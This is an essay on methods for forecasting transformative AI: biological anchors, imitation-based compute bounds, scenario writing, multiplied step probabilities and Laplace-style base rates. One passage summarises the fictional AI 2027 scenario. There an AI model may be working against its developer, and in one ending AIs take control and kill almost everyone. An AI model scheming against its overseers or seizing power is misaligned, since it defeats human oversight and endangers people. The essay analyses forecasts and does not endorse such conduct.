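Cotra's figure for evolution was 10⁴¹ operations, so even a trillionfold increase in computing power would leave a project to simulate it a million times short. Kokotajlo argued that engineers could be far more efficient than evolution, for example by starting with large-brained land animals and feeding the ones that solved puzzles.

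Kokotajlo answered 90%, and would have said 99% if he had not allowed for others' disagreement. Cotra's distribution, with its median near 10³⁵, corresponds to about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that raising this 50% to 80%, with the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, would move the median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

That estimate depends on how the forecaster spreads the 80%. Nobody was about to get a trillion times more computation, so the near-term forecast depends on the chance that a much smaller increase would be enough. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% on the first six orders of magnitude, 30% on the next six and 50% on anything beyond. After considering Kokotajlo's five projects, the forecaster cuts the 50% to 20%, which frees 30 percentage points. If the forecaster divides these between the first two ranges in proportion to their original probabilities, the first range rises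 to 32%. But the original 20% may have reflected a specific expectation, such as that language models would soon be able to do research. Simulated evolution is no evidence for that, so all 30 points might belong to the second range, leaving the first at 20%.

I find it hard to justify a figure much below 20%, though. A forecaster who is 80% sure that 12 orders of magnitude more computing power would be enough, and nearly sure that six would not, claims to know quite precisely how much is needed for something nobody has built.

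The simplest choice is to spread the 80% evenly across the 12 orders of magnitude, which gives each about 6.7% and the first six 40%. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes 6 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 10.8 years, to cover those six. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 5.8 years. With a 75% chance that someone uses the computation successfully in time, the probability of arrival by the end of either period is at least 30%. With the same view of the requirement, the forecaster's date therefore moves by five years depending on the growth rate.

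The probabilities also change as compute grows without producing transformative AI. If effective compute has grown by six orders of magnitude and the forecaster is confident that this was not enough, the 40% assigned to that range falls to zero. The next six orders of magnitude hold 40 of the remaining 60 points, so their probability rises to two thirds. Cotra made the same kind of adjustment in ruling out requirements below 10²³. The adjustment should be smaller if the computation arrived only recently, because people may not have had time to use it well.

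### An upper bound from imitating human text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to estimate the requirement without biology. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls it the Direct Approach. It starts from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers measure their average prediction error, called the loss, and have found that it falls in a regular way as models grow:

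*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and together they measure how much the model's text differs from human text.

This difference determines how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart. Suppose each token shifts an ideal judge's log odds by 0.01 on average. Going from even odds to 9 to 1 changes the log odds by about 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 200 tokens. A human judge misses much of the evidence and might need 50 times as many, or about 10,000 tokens, the length of a long article. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that if an expert could not tell a model's output from human work over a long enough stretch, the model must be about as competent as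 the people it imitates. For example, a chess model that a grandmaster could not tell from a human grandmaster within 250 moves would probably play about as well as one, since few games last that long.

To find the requirement, the forecaster works backwards, deciding how long the model has to stay undetected, then calculating how small the difference must be and how much computation that takes. The result is very uncertain because the loss falls slowly as computation increases. With the constants that researchers fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla model, staying undetected for ten times as long takes about three million times more computation. Barnett and Besiroglu's range for how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one ran from about 10 to 290 times. That 29-fold spread alone shifts the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude.

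They present the answer as a soft upper bound, since a model can be competent without being a good imitator. Programs that play Go better than any human make moves that people find strange, and an expert could easily tell them from human players. A company could likewise train an AI to get research results without training it to sound like a human researcher, possibly with far less computation. The bound is soft because the formula might not hold for training runs many orders of magnitude larger than any used to test it.

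If 10³⁵ operations would certainly be enough for transformative AI, the requirement might be 10³⁵, but it might also be 10²⁸, so the upper bound should not be treated as a best guess. A forecaster who takes 10³⁵ as the requirement gives transformative AI no chance of arriving before that amount is available, while one who also spreads probability over smaller amounts gives the earlier years some chance. Barnett's own central estimate later in 2023 was about 10³², roughly a thousandth of the bound.

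### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected biological anchors altogether. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computation from a graph. In 1988 he predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thinks that we know almost nothing about how much computation AGI requires, and that counting the brain's operations does not help.

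Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways, so comparing their wattage is useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. We know less about how a brain uses computation, but Yudkowsky expects that if we learned more, we would find comparing their computation just as useless.

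The analogy works well against Moravec's forecast and against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their total computation directly from biology. It is weaker against the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight. They base the size of the model on the brain, but estimate the amount of training from how real neural networks learn.

Yudkowsky also argued that such estimates are predictably too high. Around 2006, someone calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far off. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them, so the amount needed for AGI was always more likely to turn out below 10⁴³ than above it. The figure was therefore a poor median estimate, even for someone who didn't know what the better methods would be.

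Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report makes a similar point. By the time one route is affordable, somebody may have taken it "or any cheaper route", so the report does not depend on deep learning being the method that succeeds. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed more directly about whether the expensive route would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4 and never reach human intelligence. If so, the computation in Cotra's table would not even be an upper bound. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design would be a strong contender, given decades of further work.

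### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who had summarised the report in 2022, compared its growth assumptions with the record since 2020. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had foreseen the boom in data centres. Progress had come mostly from more computation, as the report assumed. Cotra had not allowed for longer training runs, which was a smaller error.

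The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra assumed would improve about 1.3-fold a year but which actually improved about 3-fold. Alexander puts total growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. The gap may have been even wider, since Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold.

The algorithm estimate came mainly from one study of programs that classify images. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match the 2012 result, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because many researchers had been working directly on this narrow and well-defined task. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. By 2019 the 2012 result had become an easy target with few savings left to find, while the hardest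 tasks still had many. Cotra had used image classification as a reference class for algorithms in general and adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. Cotra did acknowledge spending less time on this part of the report than on any other.

Changing the growth rate moves every anchor. The dates below start from 10²³ operations in 2020 and assume constant growth.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
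|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates are probably too early, because spending cannot keep multiplying at a constant rate once it reaches a large share of the economy. But the comparison shows why the growth rate mattered more than the choice of anchor. The dates for the smallest and largest anchors are 23 years apart at the slower rate and about 12 years apart at the faster one. The evolution anchor, which seemed absurdly large in 2020, is reached earlier at the faster rate than the medium-horizon anchor is at the slower rate.

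Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using single values for its growth rates instead of a range. For the forecaster who spreads 80% probability evenly over 12 orders of magnitude, the chance that enough computation is available within 5.8 years is about 22% if computation grows 3.6-fold a year and 40% if it grows 10.7-fold. A forecaster who thinks the two rates equally likely should say 31%, and one who uses only the slower rate will be too confident that enough computation won't be available soon. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 8%, while many forecasters now put it at about 50%.

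Alexander reports that with corrected growth rates the model gives 2030. That date comes from John Crox's 2025 recalculation of a successor model by Tom Davidson, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023 and which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's original median was 2043, and correcting the growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on Crox's lower estimate of the computation needed to automate everything, which fell from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². Crox based this on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a range of 1–10%.

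Yudkowsky's objection has had a mixed record. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and language models have improved beyond GPT-4. This was not a clean test of his guess, which concerned the exact GPT design. Since 2024, companies have also let models use much more computation when answering, which has helped them with longer tasks. Yudkowsky was right to expect that 2050 was too late, but so far the reason has been faster progress within deep learning rather than a new paradigm.

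Yudkowsky's central claim, that the anchors do not show how much computing power transformative AI really requires, remains untested because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and measured the computing power used. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecasting model's dates. This shows that the weighted average is close to the medium-horizon anchor, but it is no evidence that the real requirement is close to it.

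Alexander also argues that experience has ruled out the short horizon, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day. But this confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the experiences it learns from, which is what Cotra's horizon measures. A model might learn from short experiences and still do long tasks, and Cotra gave the short horizon 20% partly because of that possibility. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting one token at a time, so their success at longer tasks is, if anything, evidence for the short horizon.

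## How does a detailed scenario become a probability?

Some forecasters describe events instead of amounts of computation. They write out how AI development might go, month by month, or they list the steps that would have to happen and multiply the chances. Both methods must obey the conjunction rule, under which two events together can never be more probable than either one alone.

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) ≤ P(*A*)

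If a story contains ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### Why added detail persuades

Each added event makes a story less probable, but people often find the longer story easier to believe. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1983 experiments on this, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

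In case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% still ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely. Students also made this kind of mistake when they could win money. They were offered $25 if a sequence they picked turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't turn up more often, but the extra green makes it look more typical of that die.

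The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a conference of professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. No forecaster saw both questions, so neither question could affect how anyone read the other.

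The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had probably not considered. A scenario can therefore justify raising a forecast if it describes a route the forecaster had overlooked. But the forecaster then has to give the broad event at least as high a probability as the scenario.

People make the mistake less often when they count cases. In another of the 1983 experiments, 65% of people broke the rule when asked what percentage of men had some property, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men had it. It helps to read a scenario the same way, as one of many imagined futures.

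### What the AI 2027 forecast claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its AI can do most of the coding, and China steals the model. Later that year a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest model may be working against the company, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. The story has one ending in which the company races on and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and another in which it slows down and people stay in control.

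Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, told Lawfare that the scenario seemed likelier to the team than any other but that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. His median for when AI would take over AI research was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and that the rest of the team had later medians. He suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so about one future in five would move at least that fast.

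*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the forecasts behind the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best engineer about 30 times faster and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% chance of arrival between 2026 and some time after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2040, and three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. These forecasts all assume no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supplies, so the dates would be later without those assumptions.

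A scenario's most likely year, median year and probability can differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI takes over AI research before 2027 in 50, during 2027 in 200, during 2028 in 150, during 2029 in 120, and later or never in 480. The most likely year is 2027. The median is 2029, because the 500th future in order of arrival falls in that year. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 25%.

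Suppose that, of the 200 futures in which it happens in 2027, China steals the leading company's model in 60, a whistleblower leaks a memo in 12 of those 60, and a committee then votes on a slowdown in 3 of those 12. The story has a probability of 0.3% before we add the two endings, which is consistent with a 25% chance of the date. A reader who raises the 25% because the story is gripping is making the mistake that the forecasters made about Poland. It is also a mistake to lower it because the theft or the memo is unlikely, since whatever happens in 2027 will have been improbable in its details.

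A scenario that includes only the most likely event at each point would also be misleading. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland considers an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The event is unlikely in any given month, so the writer would always leave it out. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two thirds. The team therefore included some events that were individually unlikely. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story.

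### The dispute over the timeline models

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of the models behind the dates. One model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon was doubling every few months. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

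On that curve, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The total can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 wherever it starts. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, it would need 36 more doublings, but these would add only 8 months, compared with more than 13 years if the doubling time were constant. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on what AI can do today.

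The critic also found that two curves fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, with the horizon infinite by 2030 on one and still a few months on the other. The team's second model was supposed to build on a fit to a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph the team had publicised did not come from the simulation.

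Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, promised corrections and paid the critic $500. They replied that no one has data on some of the factors that matter most, such as how far AI will speed up its own development, and that leaving them out would be worse than guessing. Lifland agreed that the forecast's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. His revised models had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, but still put the probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 at 25–40%.

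The critique showed that the models were not independent evidence for the date. They mostly reflected what the forecasters already believed, although Lifland says that building them changed his views and Kokotajlo's somewhat. The critique did less to undermine the probability. Titotal did not show that 2027 was very unlikely, and someone who distrusts a model should widen the range of dates, which may leave substantial probability on early ones.

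### The revisions of 2026

The team kept revising its dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the organisation Kokotajlo founded, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods in August, and the team's dates became only slightly earlier.

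In November METR reported that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

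They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland's own median for the AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues based part of the new forecast on a procedure that turns scenarios into probabilities quite directly. Their simulation produces thousands of possible futures, each with its own growth rates. They discarded every run that did not have a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which they thought matched the record, the dates became later, because growth up to November was then slower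 than in a typical run that met only the November condition.

This procedure leaves only a few runs to draw on. They are outliers from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and the team could not confidently identify why. Simple extrapolations, which do not depend on the whole model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on the same recent data from one company.

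Other people cannot check the most important parts of that data. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then removed the key evidence from the published report as commercially sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thinks shorter timelines are right but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

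The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters urge the industry to slow down. An unconditional probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose someone puts that chance at 25%, and the chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027 at 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall probability of arrival in 2027 is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%.

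### Multiplying ten steps

Some forecasters list the steps that every path must include, rather than picking one path as a scenario writer does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to include large-scale deployment. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

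| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
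| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1%, and the five possible derailments then reduce that by a little under two thirds. The lowest probability, 16%, is based on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that AGI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more, and expected chips to become only about 100 times more efficient.

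"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get about 0.4%, and says it is hard to get above 10% with reasonable numbers. But halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80%, 16% becomes 58% and so on, raises the product to about 12%, thirty times higher. Nobody can say from experience whether the chance of inventing the algorithms was 60% or 80%, so small, defensible changes to each of the ten numbers can turn a negligible probability into an alarming one.

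### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when people list many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny one. His best-known example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave each about a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One case proves little, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but Yudkowsky plausibly explains the error by saying that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than the one they pictured in August, so his chance of surviving the sixth is far higher than 50%.

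In 2021 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities he gave to six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), which comes to about 5%. Soares thought that a person who really supposed the earlier premises true would give the later ones much higher probabilities. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

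One objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is that some of their steps are not necessary. AI could transform the economy by speeding up research before anyone has cheap robots, and chip production need not grow massively if AGI turns out to need little computation. The need for robots depends on the definition. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, and many of those are physical, so the robot step belongs there. It should be dropped if the definition is based on AI's effect on the world, as it is for transformative AI.

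Another complaint is that the estimate counts some failures twice. When a critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained that the remaining 40% was the chance of having no algorithm that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But the next two steps lower the probability again for learning time and for computation. If the 60% already requires practical learning, the separate 40% chance given to fast learning should be much higher.

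The last complaint is that people estimate the steps as though they were independent. Suppose AGI becomes cheap enough to run for under $25 an hour. The most likely reason is that it needs little computation, so it would also need few chips. Cheap AGI would also help engineers design robots and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of this, and say that their 46% for chips and power is well above what they would have given without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, though whether they raised it enough is a matter of judgement.

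Using conditional probabilities also does not fix an estimate that ignores how success in one step can make up for failure in another. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the true chance is one half, because a high value of one quantity can make up for a low value of another. Better algorithms can likewise make up for worse chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not multiplied unconditional probabilities, which is true but does not answer the objection that the steps may not all be required.

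### The case for listing the steps anyway

A forecast that isn't broken into steps still makes assumptions about them. Someone who says "30% by 2043" and agrees that all ten steps are necessary has implicitly given them an average probability of about 89% each, since the tenth root of 0.3 is 0.887. That person ought to be able to say whether 89% is right for avoiding a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that estimating each step gave them a much lower number than their intuition had. Separate estimates also let them identify which step a critic rejects, which gives them more to discuss than if one person had said only 30% and the other 1%.

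A useful check is to break down the opposite outcome as well. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must all happen for AGI to arrive by 2043, gives each an 80% chance, and gets 26% overall. The forecaster then lists six things that must all happen for it not to arrive by then, such as a long stall in algorithms, again gives each an 80% chance, and again gets 26%. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one list contains steps that aren't required or whose probabilities are too low.

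The other remedy is to add the missing routes. Suppose AGI by some date needs three things: the right algorithms (60%), cheap enough chips given the algorithms (40%), and large-scale deployment given both (50%). The product is 12%. Now suppose that if chips are not cheap enough (60%), researchers still have a 50% chance of finding a way to run the same algorithms with much less computation. This second route adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 9%, which brings the total to 21%. The total cannot exceed 30%, however many substitutes for cheap chips we add, because every route still needs the algorithms (60%) and the deployment (50%).

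### Which of the ten steps events have tested

Three and a half years of the twenty have passed, and the steps that involve software look much more likely than they did in 2023. Now that AI speeds up progress at a leading company 1.7-fold, a 60% chance of having the algorithms for AGI by 2043 looks far too low, although the speedup does not prove that those algorithms already exist. Learning speed has been less of an obstacle for digital work than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, because companies can train models on huge numbers of coding and research tasks in parallel. Physical skills, which were central to their argument, remain a harder test.

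Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that by early 2025, AI systems were on average five to ten times cheaper than people on the METR software tasks that the systems could do. An AI that did everything a person does might need far more computation, so the $25 step is not settled. But the brain-based estimate gave little reason to expect costs this low on skilled work so soon.

If we raise these three steps to 95%, 90% and 80% and leave the other seven unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to about 7%. The chance would be even higher if success with software makes robots and chip factories easier to build, as the reasoning about dependence suggests.

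The robot step and the derailments are both still unresolved. No regulation, war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far. If the risks were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk of war and regulation to rise as AGI came closer, so the lack of derailments so far is weaker evidence than that calculation implies. Their 30% estimate for derailment by regulation may even be too low if governments act on the calls for a pause.

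## How is a base rate calculated for something that has never happened?

Multiplying the chances of ten steps works only if the forecaster knows what the steps are. A forecaster who doubts that can instead treat each year of AI research as one attempt to build AGI, and use the failures so far to estimate the chance of success in later years. Most people date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives a base rate of 0 out of 64, which would mean that AGI can never arrive. That base rate doesn't help, because the same calculation would have ruled out every invention before someone made it.

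Tom Davidson worked out an alternative for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether AGI exists yet. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036, using the stricter definition of AGI, under which it must also cost no more than a human. The method deliberately leaves out everything else about what AI systems can do.

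### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day all values of this chance between 0 and 1 were equally likely. Each sunrise makes the higher values more probable. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

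For AGI, every year so far has been a failure, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + 2). After 64 years that is 1/66. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, we multiply the chances of failing in each:

P(no AGI by 2036) = 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

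The same rule gives absurdly high chances for the early years. In 1956, with no failures yet, the chance of building AGI in the first year of research would have been 1/2, and the chance of building it within ten years 10/11, or 91%. Even some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, as listed by Davidson, took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out failed projects. The answer for the early years also depends on the unit of time. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 99% if we count months and 83% if we count two-year periods, because the rule gives the first attempt a 1/2 chance however long that attempt lasts.

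Sixty-four years of failure have only partly corrected the bad starting point. Under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But someone in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, because hard projects take a long time. Davidson compares the rule to guessing that a building that has stood for one month will stand for about one month more. That guess ignores the fact that most buildings last for decades.

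### Four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and made four of its assumptions adjustable:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule has one, like the imaginary day with a sunrise.
- The start date is when we begin counting failures.
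- The trial is whatever counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a certain increase in computation.

If *f* is the first-trial probability, *v* the number of virtual successes and *n* the number of failures so far, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success, multiplying the chances of failure and cancelling as before gives the chance of success within the next *m* trials:

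P(success in the next *m* trials, after *n* failures) = *m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Laplace's *f* of 1/2 gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), the same 20%. Davidson's central value for yearly trials is 1/300, which gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

By the same formula, a person who held a first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI a 25% chance within 100 years and an even chance within 299 years, by 2255. These long-run chances are easier to compare with history than the chance of success in one particular year. Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that seems to be a mistake, since 4% is the forecast for 2036 that results from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise that forecast to 15%.

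To choose the number of virtual successes, Davidson considered someone who starts with a chance of 1/100 a year and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/600, a large drop after an unsurprising outcome. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, and after 100 years of failure it is still 1/110, though a constant chance of 1/100 a year would have given a 63% probability of success by then. Many virtual successes would suit a forecaster with a long list of close comparisons, all about equally hard. No such list exists for AGI, and he preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little here. With *f* at 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 5.1% with ten.

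The start date matters little too, provided it is reasonably recent. Starting in 2000, roughly when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, gives 4.1%, and starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent thought with symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives only 0.2%, but that calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as 2020. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted for about 139 modern years, and the forecast rose to 3.1%.

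The first-trial probability makes by far the biggest difference. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, values of 1/3000, 1/1000, 1/100 and 1/50 give a 0.5%, 1.5%, 8.9% and 12% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. Decades of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence for scepticism than people often claim. For someone who starts at 1/1000, the 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next 16 years only from 1.6% to 1.5%. A forecaster who says 1% must either have thought, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take many centuries, or have other evidence.

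### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by looking at four reference classes. He considered the argument from each class fairly weak, and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

| Reference class | Argument | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Such fields often succeed, so AI research deserves a fair chance within a century | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
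| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | The method should not predict a flood of breakthroughs when applied to all of them | Below 1/100; below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | They are rare, and AGI is less likely than "some transformative technology" | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 open conjectures each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

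For the first class, Davidson listed 11 advances from fields such as physics, medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. The lower bound of 1/3000 implies a 3% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research, and he thought anything less would be too dismissive of a serious field's central goal. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 implies a 50% chance within 50 years.

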